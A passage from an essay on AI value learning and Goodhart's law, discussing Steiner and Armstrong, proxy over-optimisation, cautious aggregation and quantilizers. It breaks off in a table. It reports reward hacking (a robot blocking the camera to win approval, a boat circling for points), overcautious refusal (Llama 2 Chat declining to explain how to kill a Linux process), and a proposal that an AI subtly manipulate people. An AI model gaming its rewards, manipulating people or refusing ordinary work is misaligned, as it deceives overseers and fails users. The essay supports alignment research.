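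The engineers also have to specify in the starting model whose wishes count. Steiner points out that choosing to learn the values of humans, rather than those of evolution, is like a meta-preference, but the engineers have to supply it before the AI has learned anything. They must also decide beforehand what counts as part of a person. If they include the smoker's nicotine dependence as part of her, its influence on what she says about her cravings counts too.

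People also change when they act on their meta-preferences. Someone who tries to become more agreeable may find her other values shifting too, including her views about what sort of person to become next. Steiner compares this to water running downhill. The water may collect in a nearby lake, which stands for a person who is still recognisable but a little more consistent. Or it may run down the Mississippi to the ocean, which stands for a state that many different people would end up in and that preserves almost nothing of their original values.

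Steiner isn't sure the picture is right, because people can change in sudden jumps. A questioner at his talk suggested that a state one jump away might count as nearby, and so might not be so bad. Steiner more or less agreed that jumps needn't ruin the picture, but he doubted that one jump is always a short distance, since he doesn't know how to measure distance. He hoped that a richer description of people might connect the states on either side of a jump, as image software can turn one face into another through a series of recognisable faces.

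### Whether the circle is acceptable

By Steiner's standard, an AI behaves badly if it models people in ways that go against their meta-preferences, but it can learn those meta-preferences only by modelling people. He admits in *Goodhart* that the standard is self-referential and says he finds this acceptable. He thinks people need no deep justification for wanting an AI to reason about them in a particular way.

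His view is easier to accept if there are no true values, because then nobody can check any method's results against them. Every other method also starts with a choice about how to model people. Engineers who assume Boltzmann rationality make that choice for everyone, while the loop at least gives the smoker a way to object to it.

But an AI can get her approval too easily. An assistant that starts by counting only her evening preferences will use those same preferences to check whether it is modelling her correctly, and find that she approves. An assistant that starts with her morning preferences will find the same. Each satisfies the meta-preferences it inferred, yet they do opposite things with the cupboard. Scientists also use some instruments to check others, but a faulty thermometer eventually gives a reading that conflicts with what they expect. The two accounts of the smoker predict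 the same behaviour, so nothing she does can favour one over the other.

Steiner could answer that this outcome troubles us only because of our own meta-preferences, such as wanting an AI to hear both of the smoker's selves, and that engineers should build these meta-preferences into the starting model. The standard may well come from them, but then the loop doesn't produce it by itself. A smoker who disagrees with the engineers can object only through a model that they designed. The loop therefore seems acceptable as an account of what makes an interpretation good, but a person's approval at the end of it is weak evidence that a particular AI has interpreted her well.

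### Armstrong's research agenda

Armstrong's *Research Agenda v0.9* (2019) also uses meta-preferences, but its goal is a single utility function. It starts from *partial preferences*. These are comparisons, such as "I wish I were rich rather than poor", that a person makes by changing only one thing in her mental model of a situation. Each has a weight that expresses how strongly she feels.

Looking for preferences in mental models avoids the theorem about behaviour because it uses evidence from inside the brain. Armstrong acknowledges that calling these comparisons "preferences" is a normative assumption. The AI would still have to work out which brain activity stands for "I" or "rich", and he hopes it could do so by checking which activity best predicts facts about the world.

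Meta-preferences then raise or lower the weights of the preferences below them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that both smokers give a weight of 5 to having a cigarette in the evening and 4 to waking without remorse:

| | Weight of the cigarette | Weight of no remorse | Difference | Cupboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No meta-preference | 5 | 4 | +1 | Open |
| First smoker disowns the craving, with weight 2 | 3 | 4 | −1 | Locked |
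| Second smoker disowns the guilt, with weight 2 | 5 | 2 | +3 | Open |
| First smoker disowns the craving, with weight 0.5 | 4.5 | 4 | +0.5 | Open |

As the last row shows, a weak wish to be a different sort of person doesn't automatically override a strong desire. Armstrong intends this, and gives the example that a vague wish to meet some formal standard shouldn't override a strong love for a particular person.

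To avoid circular references, Armstrong puts meta-preferences in order and lets each one refer only to those below it. Some still don't fit this ordering. For example, "All simple meta-preferences should count for less" is itself simple, so it reduces its own weight. A more practical problem is that people tend to reject whatever a machine tells them they really want. Armstrong suggests involving a person in building her own utility function, so that she is more likely to accept it. He also suggests that if the people building the AI were confident that the result was fairly safe, they might want the AI to subtly manipulate her towards it. A reader objected that people who discovered the manipulation would trust the AI less and rebel more.

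*Full toy model for preference learning* works through the method with an imaginary robot that sorts blue eggs and red cubes from a conveyor belt into bins. The robot dislikes the belt carrying an egg towards the exit, but has no preference between an egg on the belt and one on the floor. A utility function needs a number for both, so the method gives the two groups of outcomes the same average. As a result, some positions on the belt get a positive score, although intuitively none of them should. The robot also has a strong meta-preference that only the bins should matter, which removes these scores.

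The robot was lucky to have that meta-preference. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* criticises utility functions for neglecting values that people can't compare, and the toy model shows what can happen when a method has to compare them anyway. If a smoker has never weighed her health against her pleasure, the method would still assign a number to each, possibly using a rule about averages.

### Why Armstrong wants a single score

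Armstrong's agenda aims for a utility function because he thinks one is much more likely than other kinds of preferences to stay the same when an AI modifies itself. He expects human preferences to become fixed before long, and would rather deliberately build something stable than let an unstable mixture change until it settles. Utility functions are also easier to transfer between machines or situations.

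Steiner also worries about drift, which in his picture can end in the ocean. But a single score requires a way to weigh wants from different models of a person against each other, and nobody yet knows how to find one. He would rather have an AI learn the models themselves. Neither position is clearly right. Stability is valuable only if the utility function is a good one, because a stable mistake is harder to correct. But an AI without a fixed aim could change in ways nobody chose.

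In *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, Steiner criticises the agenda's design more than its aim. He thinks it has too many hand-designed parts. Researchers in image recognition spent years designing features for computers to look for, and then found that much larger models with almost no hand-designed features worked better. He also compares the agenda to a plan for a dam by someone who hasn't yet studied steel and water.

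Another criticism is that people are unreliable about meta-preferences, often recommending ways of combining wants that would be disastrous if an AI followed them. Armstrong's method combines answers to many separate questions, without an explicit model of the person to keep them consistent. It might record "always do what I'd want after hearing a good argument" from someone who finds every argument convincing. Armstrong had noticed this danger, and hoped that the number of conflicting theories such a person could come to believe would cancel it out.

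Steiner's own loop relies on the same unreliable people. His advantage is that a model of the whole person could show that she says this sort of thing just after winning an argument and ignores it for the rest of the week. But finding such a model is also on his list of unsolved problems.

Armstrong designed his method to be adequate rather than elegant, and argues that even a rough version would avoid the worst outcomes. For example, an AI might try to end all human contact because contact can be painful. If people can see at once that this would violate their preferences, a very intelligent AI should be able to see it too. A reader asked how anyone could be confident that the ideal version of the method captures what people care about, since an AI's intelligence would only help it approximate that ideal. Armstrong pointed to the arguments in his agenda and agreed that the question needed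 more research.

### Telling a language model how to see you

People can state their meta-preferences directly to a chatbot. The smoker could type "when I ask for the key in the evening, treat it as a craving". In 2022, Steiner was not satisfied with the ways of acting on such statements. He thought that a person's description of how she wanted to be modelled would not easily change how a language model modelled her.

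Her sentence is more text for the model to read. An ordinary conversation doesn't change the numbers the model learned in training, and those numbers determine how it interprets everything she types, including the instruction. The model may treat the sentence mainly as evidence of how people who write such things expect a chatbot to reply. It could then agree with her and describe her evening requests as cravings whenever she asked, but still treat "I've had a terrible day, just tonight" as a sincere change of mind.

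A request for deeper reflection could fail in the same way. Steiner suggests that a model asked what people would want if they knew more and were closer to who they wished to be will look for whatever usually goes with the idea of self-improvement, without working through any actual self-improvement. People do much the same when they ask themselves what a better person would do.

The model's concepts might also differ from the speaker's. In the discussion under *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, Steiner gave the example of a wish to stay healthy. Today, an AI could interpret "healthy" as a description of how each organ should work, and nobody would notice. With better technology, someone who wants to be healthy might be glad to replace her organs with machines, but an AI with that interpretation would refuse. A critic replied that people's brains also differ, yet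 travellers learn the values of foreigners quite well, and suggested that an AI should find the cases where its interpretations conflict and ask about those. Steiner answered that travellers can talk to people and learn their concepts, and that people's answers about unfamiliar cases are often poor.

Experiments by Starace and Soule (2026) partly support this worry. Written descriptions were enough to give a language model's characters recognisable motives, but the model's safety training probably kept one "chaotic evil" character from acting as described. So descriptions can change a model's behaviour considerably, but training can override them. However, the model was playing characters rather than interpreting a user, and larger models may follow descriptions better.

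Zhu and colleagues' 2025 work on forgetful people suggests a different design. Their assistant has an explicit model of the user, with a setting for how fast her memory decays. Such a model gives engineers something definite to change when a user says how she wants to be interpreted. If she said "assume that I forget things", they could connect her words directly to that setting. Zhu and colleagues didn't test this, and no single setting corresponds to "treat my evening self as a craving".

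### Preferences that change while an AI learns them

An assistant that asks a person what she wants may change her answer. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review evidence from psychology and economics that people often form their preferences when asked for them. More people favour a medical treatment when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its death rate, although both give the same odds. The wording and order of survey questions also affect the answers.

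Choosing can change preferences too. After making a choice, people often value the chosen option more and the rejected one less. Kanwal and Tran report that this happens most when the original preference was weak or uncertain. This complicates value learning because those are the preferences an assistant has most reason to ask about.

In one experiment, researchers placed simple automated agents in a network of people. The agents encouraged cooperation between certain pairs, and cooperation rose across the whole network. This shows that even basic AI can change what people do. It is less clear whether the agents changed what people valued, because people who had always wanted to cooperate might do so more once they expected others to join in.

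*Learning (meta-)preferences* refers to an earlier warning that an AI could influence people's preferences by how it presents the issues. Armstrong tries to limit this influence by asking only short hypothetical questions that don't put a person in an unusual state of mind, and by aiming at the person's preferences around one moment. The danger grows if the AI also tries to satisfy the preferences it is learning, because it then has a reason to ask questions that produce preferences it can easily satisfy. Armstrong thinks engineers can remove this incentive, but removing it wouldn't stop accidental influence.

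Kanwal and Tran conclude that an AI can't avoid shaping what people want, so engineers should control how it does. They want changes in people's values to be coherent, free of manipulation and acceptable on reflection to the people concerned. For the smoker, the last condition brings back the problem of the two selves. If the assistant discusses her health with her every morning, she may come to agree that her morning self should count for more, but chatting with it over a cigarette every evening may persuade her that it shouldn't.

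## Acting when reasonable interpretations disagree

Even after the smoker has explained how she wants others to interpret her, her assistant may still have several reasonable interpretations, and it has to decide what to do about the cupboard. Goodhart's law is the main reason not to pick one interpretation and take whichever action ranks highest under it. An assistant that sets out to reduce her smoking can end up putting a sedative in her tea, and this can happen in several ways.

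### Four ways for a measure to fail

Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes them more formally. In each, a regulator, such as a government or a teacher, cares about a goal G but can act only on a measure M.

The *regressional* mechanism comes from noise. Suppose M is G plus a random error, and G and the error follow the same bell-shaped curve centred on zero. If an option's M is 4, we should expect its G to be about 2, because a high M is usually due partly to a high G and partly to luck. The option with the highest M still has the highest expected G, but its G will tend to be lower than its M.

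In the *extremal* mechanism, the highest scores occur in conditions where the old relationship no longer holds. For example, wind gauges may read too low once the wind exceeds their design limits, so someone who judges storm damage from the readings would underestimate the damage from the worst storms.

The *causal* mechanism starts when the regulator intervenes. A teacher who alters her pupils' marks raises the marks without teaching them anything. This can happen even to a regulator who understands the situation perfectly. For example, building many windmills on a windy site changes the wind there. *Surrogate Metric Evaluation is a Causal Inference Problem*, a conference talk, makes the related point about AI that a correlation between a measure and its target does not show whether the target will keep improving as engineers push the measure higher.

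In the *adversarial* mechanism, somebody with other aims exploits the measure. The usual example is a possibly untrue story about colonial India, in which the British authorities offered a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it.

All four descriptions compare M with G, the true goal.

According to *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, optimising a noisy measure as hard as possible is safe if huge errors are extremely rare, but not if the errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that huge ones occur now and then. Suppose someone searches a register for the oldest person in a country. If the clerks are never wrong by more than a year or two, the top entry will be somebody very old. If they occasionally type an extra digit, the top entry will be a typing error, and the person could be any age.

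A commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic* objected that this analysis treats the error as independent of the value. Smiles on human-looking faces usually indicate happy humans, but not in a world with more imitation humans than real ones. Hard optimisation leads to the situations where errors like this are large, so the regressional and extremal mechanisms are difficult to separate in practice.

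### Measuring the effect against a known reward

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) measured how often the law applies to simulated agents. They generated small artificial environments, such as grids and branching paths, and gave each one a true reward function. They made proxies by mixing the true reward with a second, randomly drawn one. They then had an agent pursue each proxy with increasing pressure, from acting at random to following the best policy for the proxy, and tracked the true reward.

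In 19.3 per cent of the experiments, the true reward rose at first and then fell. The figure partly reflects how the researchers made the proxies, so it isn't an estimate for proxies that engineers design. The same pattern also occurs in larger systems. Karwowski and colleagues cite work by Leo Gao and colleagues, who trained a language model on a learned reward and found a similar rise and fall. The effect was less pronounced when the reward model was larger or had more data.

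Their explanation is geometric. Each policy corresponds to a point that records how often the agent takes each action in each situation. The possible points form a shape with flat sides, and each reward function corresponds to a direction. An agent that starts inside the shape can move straight in the proxy's direction until it reaches a side. It then has to turn and move along that side, which may lower the true reward.

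Suppose a school can give up to ten hours a week to reading and up to ten to drilling for the test. The test score is 3 × reading + drilling, but education is 3 × reading − drilling, because drilling puts the pupils off learning. The fastest way to raise the score is to add three hours of reading for every hour of drilling, until reading reaches ten hours.

| | Reading | Drilling | Test score | Education |
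|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 4 | 5 | 17 | 7 |
| When reading reaches its limit | 10 | 7 | 37 | 23 |
| When drilling reaches its limit | 10 | 10 | 40 | 20 |

Karwowski and colleagues use this geometry to decide when to stop. Their rule needs an upper limit θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward, where 0° means that the two rank all policies alike and 180° means that they are opposites. The agent should stop when:

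proxy gained per unit of movement < sin θ × the steepest possible gain

For the school, the steepest possible gain is 3.16 points per unit of movement and the true angle is about 37°, so the threshold is 0.6 × 3.16, or 1.9. After the turn, the score rises by only 1 point per hour of drilling, so the rule stops the school at the turn, when education is at its peak of 23. If the school had wrongly believed that the angle was at most 15°, the threshold would have been 0.8 and the school would have kept drilling.

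The rule prevented the fall in every experiment, but it lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It is pessimistic by design, because it stops as soon as any true reward within the limit could start to fall. If the test score had been a perfect measure of education, stopping at the turn would have needlessly given up the last 3 points.

Later work examines how much of a "true reward" such arguments need. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* discusses a model by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell in which a proxy leaves out some of the things that matter. Because resources are limited, maximising the proxy eventually drives everything it leaves out to the lowest possible level. In one example, the true value is happiness (*x*) plus beauty (*y*), and the limit on resources is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. Maximising happiness alone ends with about 4.25 of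 happiness and no beauty. The true value therefore falls if the world starts with 3 of each, but rises slightly if it starts with 2 of each.

Neth concludes that maximising a proxy will eventually make things worse than they are now if the proxy leaves out something so important that no world with the least possible amount of it is as good as the present one. This condition requires only a ranking of possible worlds from better to worse, not a unique scale of value, and the ranking can leave some pairs of worlds unranked.

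### Why value learning looks hopeless

In the usual form of Goodhart's law, which Steiner calls *Absolute Goodhart*, optimising a proxy makes it diverge from a person's one true set of values. Any set of values that an AI learns from people is a complicated proxy, so the law seems to apply to value learning however good the method is. Better data can narrow the gap between the learned values and the true ones, but a strong optimiser will look for whatever gap remains. Nobody can measure the gap, because that would require knowing the true values.

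Even a correct description of the values might not be enough. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that training never makes an AI satisfy its objective perfectly, because the model can only approximate the objective, the training data is limited, and training stops short of the best solution. These errors add to any errors in the description of the values.

Knowing that Goodhart's law applies doesn't help much. *All I know is Goodhart* considers an agent that knows only that maximising its proxy would be worse, by its true values, than following some default policy. That rules out more than half of the possible true values, weighted by probability. The agent learns to avoid one extreme policy, but what it should do instead can still depend on which of the remaining possible values are its true ones.

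The stopping rule doesn't help the smoker's assistant, because nobody can give it a limit on the angle. The two observers' reward functions point in opposite directions for the cupboard. If the angle could be 90° or more, the assistant can't be sure that any step is an improvement.

### Comparing interpretations with each other

If people have no single set of true values, Absolute Goodhart compares the proxy with something that doesn't exist. Steiner proposes *Relative Goodhart* instead. He replaces "proxy" with "one model" of a person's values, and "true values" with other reasonable models, especially the ones that seem obvious when people talk the matter through. Each of Garrabrant's mechanisms then describes a way for one model to come apart from the rest:

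| Mechanism | Compared with true values | Compared with other reasonable models |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | A high score on the proxy is partly error | A high score on one model partly reflects that model's peculiarities, so the others will tend to rate the choice lower |
| Extremal | Extreme scores occur where the proxy no longer tracks the true values | Extreme scores occur where models that used to agree no longer do |
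| Causal | An act can raise the proxy and leave the true values unsatisfied | An act can satisfy a want in one model and leave a related want in another unsatisfied |
| Adversarial | Others exploit the gap between the proxy and the true values | Others exploit the AI's reliance on one model |

The smoker's assistant could run into all four. If it picks the evening plan that scores highest on one model of her, part of that score will probably come from a quirk of the model. Giving her the sedative that brings her cigarette count to zero would be an extremal failure. The assistant could also give her a pill that stops her feeling remorse in the morning, which would satisfy her wish to wake without remorse but not her underlying wish to have spent the evening without smoking. And if a tobacco company learns that the assistant counts only her evening requests, it can advertise to her in the evening.

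Steiner adds a version of the causal problem that arises when one model is more detailed than another. For example, a detailed model might describe his evening of dancing as a series of sensations. A machine that produced those sensations while he lay in bed would score well under the detailed model, although he wouldn't have gone dancing.

The title of his series, *Reducing Goodhart*, has two meanings. Reducing something can mean explaining it in more basic terms, as physicists explained heat by the motion of molecules. Relative Goodhart does this by describing the failures without appealing to true values. Reducing can also mean making smaller, and Steiner hopes that his version will help with that too, since an AI can check one model against another even though it can't check either against unknown true values.

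Despite that advantage, somebody still has to decide which models are reasonable. If the mirror-image account of the smoker counted as reasonable, every choice would be controversial, so Relative Goodhart needs normative assumptions to exclude that account.

For easy problems, the change of wording makes no difference. Under every reasonable model, the dolphin trainers wanted a clean pool, so we can use the models together in place of a true value. The smoker's sedative is nearly as easy. Both observers rank a drugged evening below an ordinary one, so we can call the sedative a failure without deciding whether she wants to quit. This also fits Neth's condition, which allows a ranking with gaps.

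Agreement between models is weaker evidence if they all leave out the same thing. Neth warns that even a set of proxies can miss what matters if nobody can measure it. Suppose every model of the smoker came from records of her cigarettes and sleep. None of them would include her friendships, so cancelling dinner with the friends she smokes with might score well under all of them.

### The domain of validity

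Newton's laws of motion work well for cars and planets, but not for objects moving at a large fraction of the speed of light. A textbook can print a warning about this beside the laws. Steiner considers attaching a similar warning to each model of a person's preferences, but he also suggests comparing many models and trusting them less the more they disagree. The *domain of validity* is the range of situations in which reasonable models of a person's preferences roughly agree, and it has no sharp boundary.

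The models have to agree about what she wants, not just about what she will do. Steiner says that if two models always predict the same behaviour but completely disagree about preferences in some situations, those situations lie outside the domain. By that test, the smoker's kitchen at nine in the evening is outside it. Advice to stay inside the domain therefore doesn't settle what the assistant should do about the cupboard. It is only a reason not to add to the disagreement, for instance by giving her a drug that permanently removes the craving. One observer would call that a cure, and the other would say the assistant had taken away something she enjoyed.

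Steiner thinks people would want an AI to keep the world within the situations where models of human preferences agree, so he treats caution as a meta-preference. *Goodhart* claims that there is no indescribable paradise in the strange situations where the models disagree. On that view, the concept of human preferences breaks down in those situations, and an enormous score from one model is a symptom of the breakdown.

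### Ten opinions about a meal

An AI might leave the domain of validity because one model promises so much. Steiner imagines an AI with ten models of someone's taste in food. Nine of them rate a strange meal at 2 out of 10, and the tenth rates it at 1,000 out of 10. Suppose that all ten rate an ordinary meal at 7. Which meal the AI serves depends on how it combines the scores:

| Rule | Strange meal | Ordinary meal | Meal chosen |
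|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score from any model | 1,000 | 7 | Strange |
| Mean | 101.8 | 7 | Strange |
| Median | 2 | 7 | Ordinary |
| Lowest score from any model | 2 | 7 | Ordinary |
| Mean less one standard deviation | about −198 | 7 | Ordinary |
| Mean, after cutting every score above 10 down to 10 | 2.8 | 7 | Ordinary |

Steiner suggests giving more weight to pessimistic models than to optimistic ones, or even subtracting something when the models disagree. The second idea needs care. The standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores spread, is about 299 for the strange meal. Subtracting it gives the meal −198, though no model rates it below 2. The same rule would rank the strange meal below one that all ten models rate at −100, even though every model rates the strange meal higher.

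The rules also assume that a point means the same thing in every model. Suppose the tenth model used units a hundred times as large, so that it rated the strange meal at 10 and the ordinary one at 0.07. Its preferences would be the same, but the mean ratings would be 2.8 for the strange meal and 6.3 for the ordinary one, so the AI would serve the ordinary meal.

Comparing the meals by their lowest scores avoids that problem, but the result depends on where each model puts its zero. If we subtract 1,000 from all the tenth model's scores, that model gives the strange meal 0 and the ordinary meal −993. The strange meal's lowest score is then 0 and the ordinary meal's is −993, so the cautious rule favours the strange meal.

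We could rescale every model so that its worst available meal gets 0 and its best gets 10. With only the ordinary and strange meals on the menu, the ordinary one then wins by an average score of 9 to 1. If we add a poisonous dish, nine models rate it at −993, and the tenth, which doesn't count the poison as bad, rates it at 7. After rescaling, the nine models score the strange meal 9.95 and the ordinary one 10, because the gap between them is tiny compared with the gap to the poison. The tenth still scores the strange meal 10 and the ordinary one 0. Adding a dish that nobody would order has made the strange meal win, by about 9.96 to 9.

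Counting how many models rank each meal first needs no common scale, and the ordinary meal wins by nine votes to one. But somebody has to decide what counts as a separate model. Twenty slight variations on the tenth model would outnumber the other nine, and those nine may also be near copies of each other.

For the smoker, the choice of zero can decide what happens to the cupboard. In the original example, a cigarette leaves her 8 worse off on the first observer's account and 5 better off on the second's. Suppose that the assistant scores the present arrangement as 0 and makes a change only if the lowest score for the change is above 0:

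| Present arrangement | Possible change | First observer | Second observer | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cupboard locked | Open it, and she smokes | −8 | +5 | −8 |
| Cupboard open, and she smokes | Lock it | +8 | −5 | −5 |

The assistant leaves the cupboard as it found it in both cases. When interpretations disagree, a cautious rule like this favours the status quo, which may have come about by accident.

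### Whether caution depends on denying true values

Steiner argues that this sort of caution makes no sense if one of the models is true and we don't know which. The ten models would then be ten hypotheses about the meal. The standard approach is to update their probabilities as evidence comes in and average their scores, weighted by probability. If the ten are equally likely, the average is 101.8, and a diner who refuses the strange meal is making a mistake.

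But someone who believes in a true score can still have a good reason to refuse. Estimates contain errors, and the option with the highest estimate is likely to be one whose error happened to be large and positive. Statisticians call this the *optimiser's curse*. A standard correction moves each estimate towards the average for options of its kind, and moves unreliable estimates further:

corrected score = average + (estimate − average) × S / (S + N)

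S is the variance (the squared standard deviation) of the true scores, and N is the variance of the error in the estimate. Suppose the true scores of meals have an average of 5 and a variance of 4. If the estimate of 7 for the ordinary meal has an error variance of 1, its corrected score is 5 + 2 × 4/5, or 6.6. For the strange meal, we could use the disagreement between the models as a rough guide to the error, which gives a variance of about 90,000. Its estimate of 101.8 then falls to 5.004, so the diner orders the ordinary meal.

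A reader questioned whether the curse should change anyone's choice. If every estimate were equally noisy, the correction would lower the highest scores but not change their order. Steiner agreed, but said the noise isn't equal when an AI fits a curve to data, because the possible curves stay close together near the data points and diverge further away. He accepted that correcting for the curse would then make the AI stick close to its data.

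So his claim is too strong. People who believe in true values also have a reason to avoid options that the models score very differently, but only if they treat the scores as noisy estimates. If there really is a one-in-ten chance that the meal is worth 1,000, the mean already accounts for the uncertainty and needs no correction.

Evidence also affects the two reasons for caution differently. A diner who believes in a true score could taste a spoonful of the strange meal, reduce the error and perhaps order it. On Steiner's view, some disagreements will remain after all the evidence is in, and so will the reason for caution about them.

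Engineers who train chatbots already keep their behaviour close to what is familiar, without settling this question. RLHF Book's *Lecture 9*, from a course on training with human feedback, says that the main remedy for over-optimisation in practice is a *KL penalty*, which reduces the chatbot's reward as its answers become less like those of the model it started from.

### When every option is unfamiliar

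An AI whose purpose is to change things cannot easily stay close to familiar situations. A reader of *Goodhart* objected that sometimes every option is unlike anything in the past, especially if people want AI to invent new technologies. Refusing to act doesn't avoid unfamiliar situations, because the world would keep changing without the AI.

An unfamiliar situation can still be inside the domain of validity. A vaccine against a new disease is unfamiliar, but it would be good according to almost every reasonable model of what people want. The harmless cigarette is different, because models of the smoker that agree about every ordinary cigarette can disagree about this one. An AI could therefore invent a great deal without leaving the domain, as long as it checked each invention against each model.

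It also matters how the AI came to consider an option. The reader agreed that situations are most dangerous when an optimiser has picked them out because a model gives them an extreme score. The models may be slightly wrong about a new medicine that is slightly outside the range of past experience. But if a plan came first among a billion because one model scored it very highly, that score is much more likely to result from an error in the model.

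These answers don't cover technologies that change what a person is. Steiner gives the example of destructive uploading, in which a machine copies someone's mind into a computer and destroys the original brain. Similar people might disagree about whether this is good for them, and the same person might feel differently if they had read the same books in a different order. An AI that has to decide whether to offer uploading can't use a rule about staying inside the domain, because offering it and withholding it are both controversial.

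### What caution costs

Karwowski and colleagues measured the losses of 10 to 44 per cent in tiny artificial worlds, so we can't tell from them how much we would lose through caution elsewhere. *Goodhart* accepts that avoiding unfamiliar situations could mean giving up a great deal for anyone with large ambitions, such as rebuilding the galaxy. Caution can also lead to losses on a small scale. Suppose that nine models of a woman, based on her fear of water, rate a swimming lesson at 2, while a tenth, based on her love of other sports, rates it at 9. A cautious assistant would never suggest the lesson, even though she might have loved it.

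Engineers can also optimise too hard for caution. RLHF Book gives the example of Llama 2 Chat, a chatbot from 2023. When a user asked how to kill a Linux process, a routine way to stop a program, the chatbot refused on the grounds that it is wrong to terminate any process or life form.

Neth discusses a kind of caution that gives up less, in which an AI pursues the best available proxy until people notice that things are getting worse. They then stop the AI, look for a better proxy and start again. People need to know only whether the true value is going up or down, without measuring it. But they have to notice in time, and the AI has to let them switch it off. With the smoker, her two observers would also have to agree on what "worse" means, and they don't.

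Another way to limit the loss is to gather more information when the interpretations start to disagree, instead of stopping for good. Karwowski and colleagues suggest that an AI could use their stopping rule to recognise when it needs to know more about the true reward. For the woman who is afraid of water, that could mean ten minutes in the shallow end with an instructor, with the freedom to leave whenever she liked. All ten models could then be checked against how she reacted. The smoker's assistant would learn much less from a trial evening with the cupboard open, because both observers already expect her to smoke.

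## How to check a proposed value-learning system

Before the smoker hands over the key to her cupboard, somebody should judge whether the assistant interprets her well. The assessor has no true values to check it against, and accurate predictions aren't enough. In *Goodhart*, Steiner lists four qualities that he looks for in a proposed system, and an assessor can use them as questions:

1. *Does it respond to the full range of human values?* An assistant that records only cigarettes and sleep won't notice that she misses her friends.
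2. *Can people express meta-preferences to it?* If she tells it how to interpret her evening requests, its interpretation should change.
3. *Is it cautious about unfamiliar situations?* It should be slow to leave the domain of validity, where reasonable models of her preferences roughly agree.
4. *Does it avoid plainly bad outcomes?* It shouldn't drug her tea.

Steiner also challenges anyone who has a favourite procedure for finding people's values to state exactly how it models people, justify that model, and compare it with reasonable alternatives. Suppose the assistant's designers reply that it assumes Boltzmann rationality, because the formula is simple and most of their colleagues use it. The assessor could ask them to run the same records through a model with present bias and list the situations in which the two models give different advice. Most of the smoker's day wouldn't be on the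 list, but the cupboard at nine in the evening would. The list would show the designers that their choice of model changes the advice there, which they may not have known, but it wouldn't show which model is better.

### Mispredicting the machine and misreading people

The designers of the AI that drove its boat in circles in CoastRunners knew they wanted a boat that crossed the finish line quickly, but they were wrong about what an AI would do to get a high score. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) mentions simulated creatures that evolved to walk as fast as possible, and did it by growing large legs and falling over. But Steiner points out that rewarding the score works well for Breakout, a game about knocking out bricks with a ball, because the game offers no such shortcut.

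A system can also misread people by learning from ratings that "good" means whatever makes somebody click a button to approve. It may predict the clicks very accurately, but it cannot represent the difference between a good outcome and one that somebody has called good. This happened in 2017, when Paul Christiano and colleagues used people's comparisons to train a simulated robot to pick up a ball. The robot won approval by putting its hand between the ball and the camera.

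An assessor will usually notice a wrong prediction quickly. Anyone who watched the boat for a minute could see that it wasn't racing, and the designers could change the score without revising their view of what people want. A wrong interpretation of what people want is harder to spot because approval figures go up, and the system counts each new click as evidence that it is doing well. Evidence of the error has to come from outside the ratings, perhaps from a second camera or from a rater who reconsiders the next day.

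Suppose the smoker's assistant learns from a thumbs-up button. She presses it at nine in the evening whenever the cupboard opens, but rarely in the morning, when she is late for work. The assistant learns to open the cupboard, and its approval rating rises. The observer who thinks she wants to quit would consider this a serious failure. The other observer agrees with opening the cupboard, but should still worry if the assistant does it to get a thumbs-up.

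### Steiner's verdicts on three approaches

Steiner applies his criteria to several ways of building a value-learning system. His verdicts are roughly these:

| | Human supervision | Limits on large effects | Imitation of human reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range of values | Broad with unlimited feedback, but narrower if people only judge finished plans | Little help | Broad |
| Meta-preferences | Unclear | People can adjust the settings, but can't turn one method into another | A restricted but important set |
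| Caution | Usually, because the supervisors are cautious | The main strength | Yes, through imitated human judgement |
| Plainly bad outcomes | Very good while people understand what the AI is doing | Little help if the bad outcome is a familiar one | Better than people |

Supervision can be as simple as spending more effort on checking. The dolphin trainers could have inspected the whole pool before giving a reward, so that the dolphins gained nothing by tearing up litter. The designers try to make faking a good result harder for the AI than achieving one. Steiner thinks this works, slowly, while people understand the AI's actions, and fails dramatically once they don't. For example, a second camera would expose the robot's trick with the ball, but only because somebody knows where to put it.

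Tools that show what is going on inside an AI might help supervisors keep up. Steiner doubts that they avoid the original problem, because a tool that translates an AI's reasoning for people has to learn how people want things explained.

Steiner's verdict on plainly bad outcomes seems right for the pool, because everybody wanted it clean. His verdict on the range of values is too generous. If the smoker's two observers supervised her assistant, they would give the same evening opposite ratings, and inspecting it more closely wouldn't make them agree. On meta-preferences, he gives both an optimistic and a pessimistic view. Direct feedback may teach an AI to interpret its supervisors sensibly, so they have less need to explain how they want to be interpreted. Or it may produce good behaviour for a while without ever teaching the AI the kind of reasoning that people want it to use.

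### Mild optimisation with a quantilizer

Designers can also limit how much an AI changes, how much power it gains, or how hard it pursues its score. One way to do the last of these is the *quantilizer*, which Jessica Taylor proposed while she was at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives a summary. A quantilizer chooses an action like this:

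1. Start with a *base distribution*, such as the actions a person might take and how likely each one is.
2. Rank the actions by an imperfect score.
3. Keep only the top part of the distribution, for example the top 10 per cent.
4. Choose at random from that part, in proportion to the original probabilities.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) contains a toy model that is small enough to work through by hand. A chatbot has five possible answers to a question:

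| Answer | How often it normally comes up | True value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0 |
| B | 30% | 0.5 |
| C | 16% | 0.9 |
| D | 3.5% | 0.4 |
| E | 0.5% | 0.1 |

The imperfect score ranks E first, then D, C, B and A. It is accurate for the three common answers and badly wrong for the two rare ones. A program that maximises the score always gives answer E, which is worth 0.1, less than the average of 0.31 for the chatbot's normal behaviour.

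A quantilizer that keeps the top 10 per cent keeps all of E and D, which make up 4 percentage points, and fills the other 6 with C. It therefore answers E 5 per cent of the time, D 35 per cent and C 60 per cent, for an average of 0.005 + 0.14 + 0.54, or about 0.69. The result depends on how much of the distribution it keeps:

| Part kept | Average true value |
|---|---|
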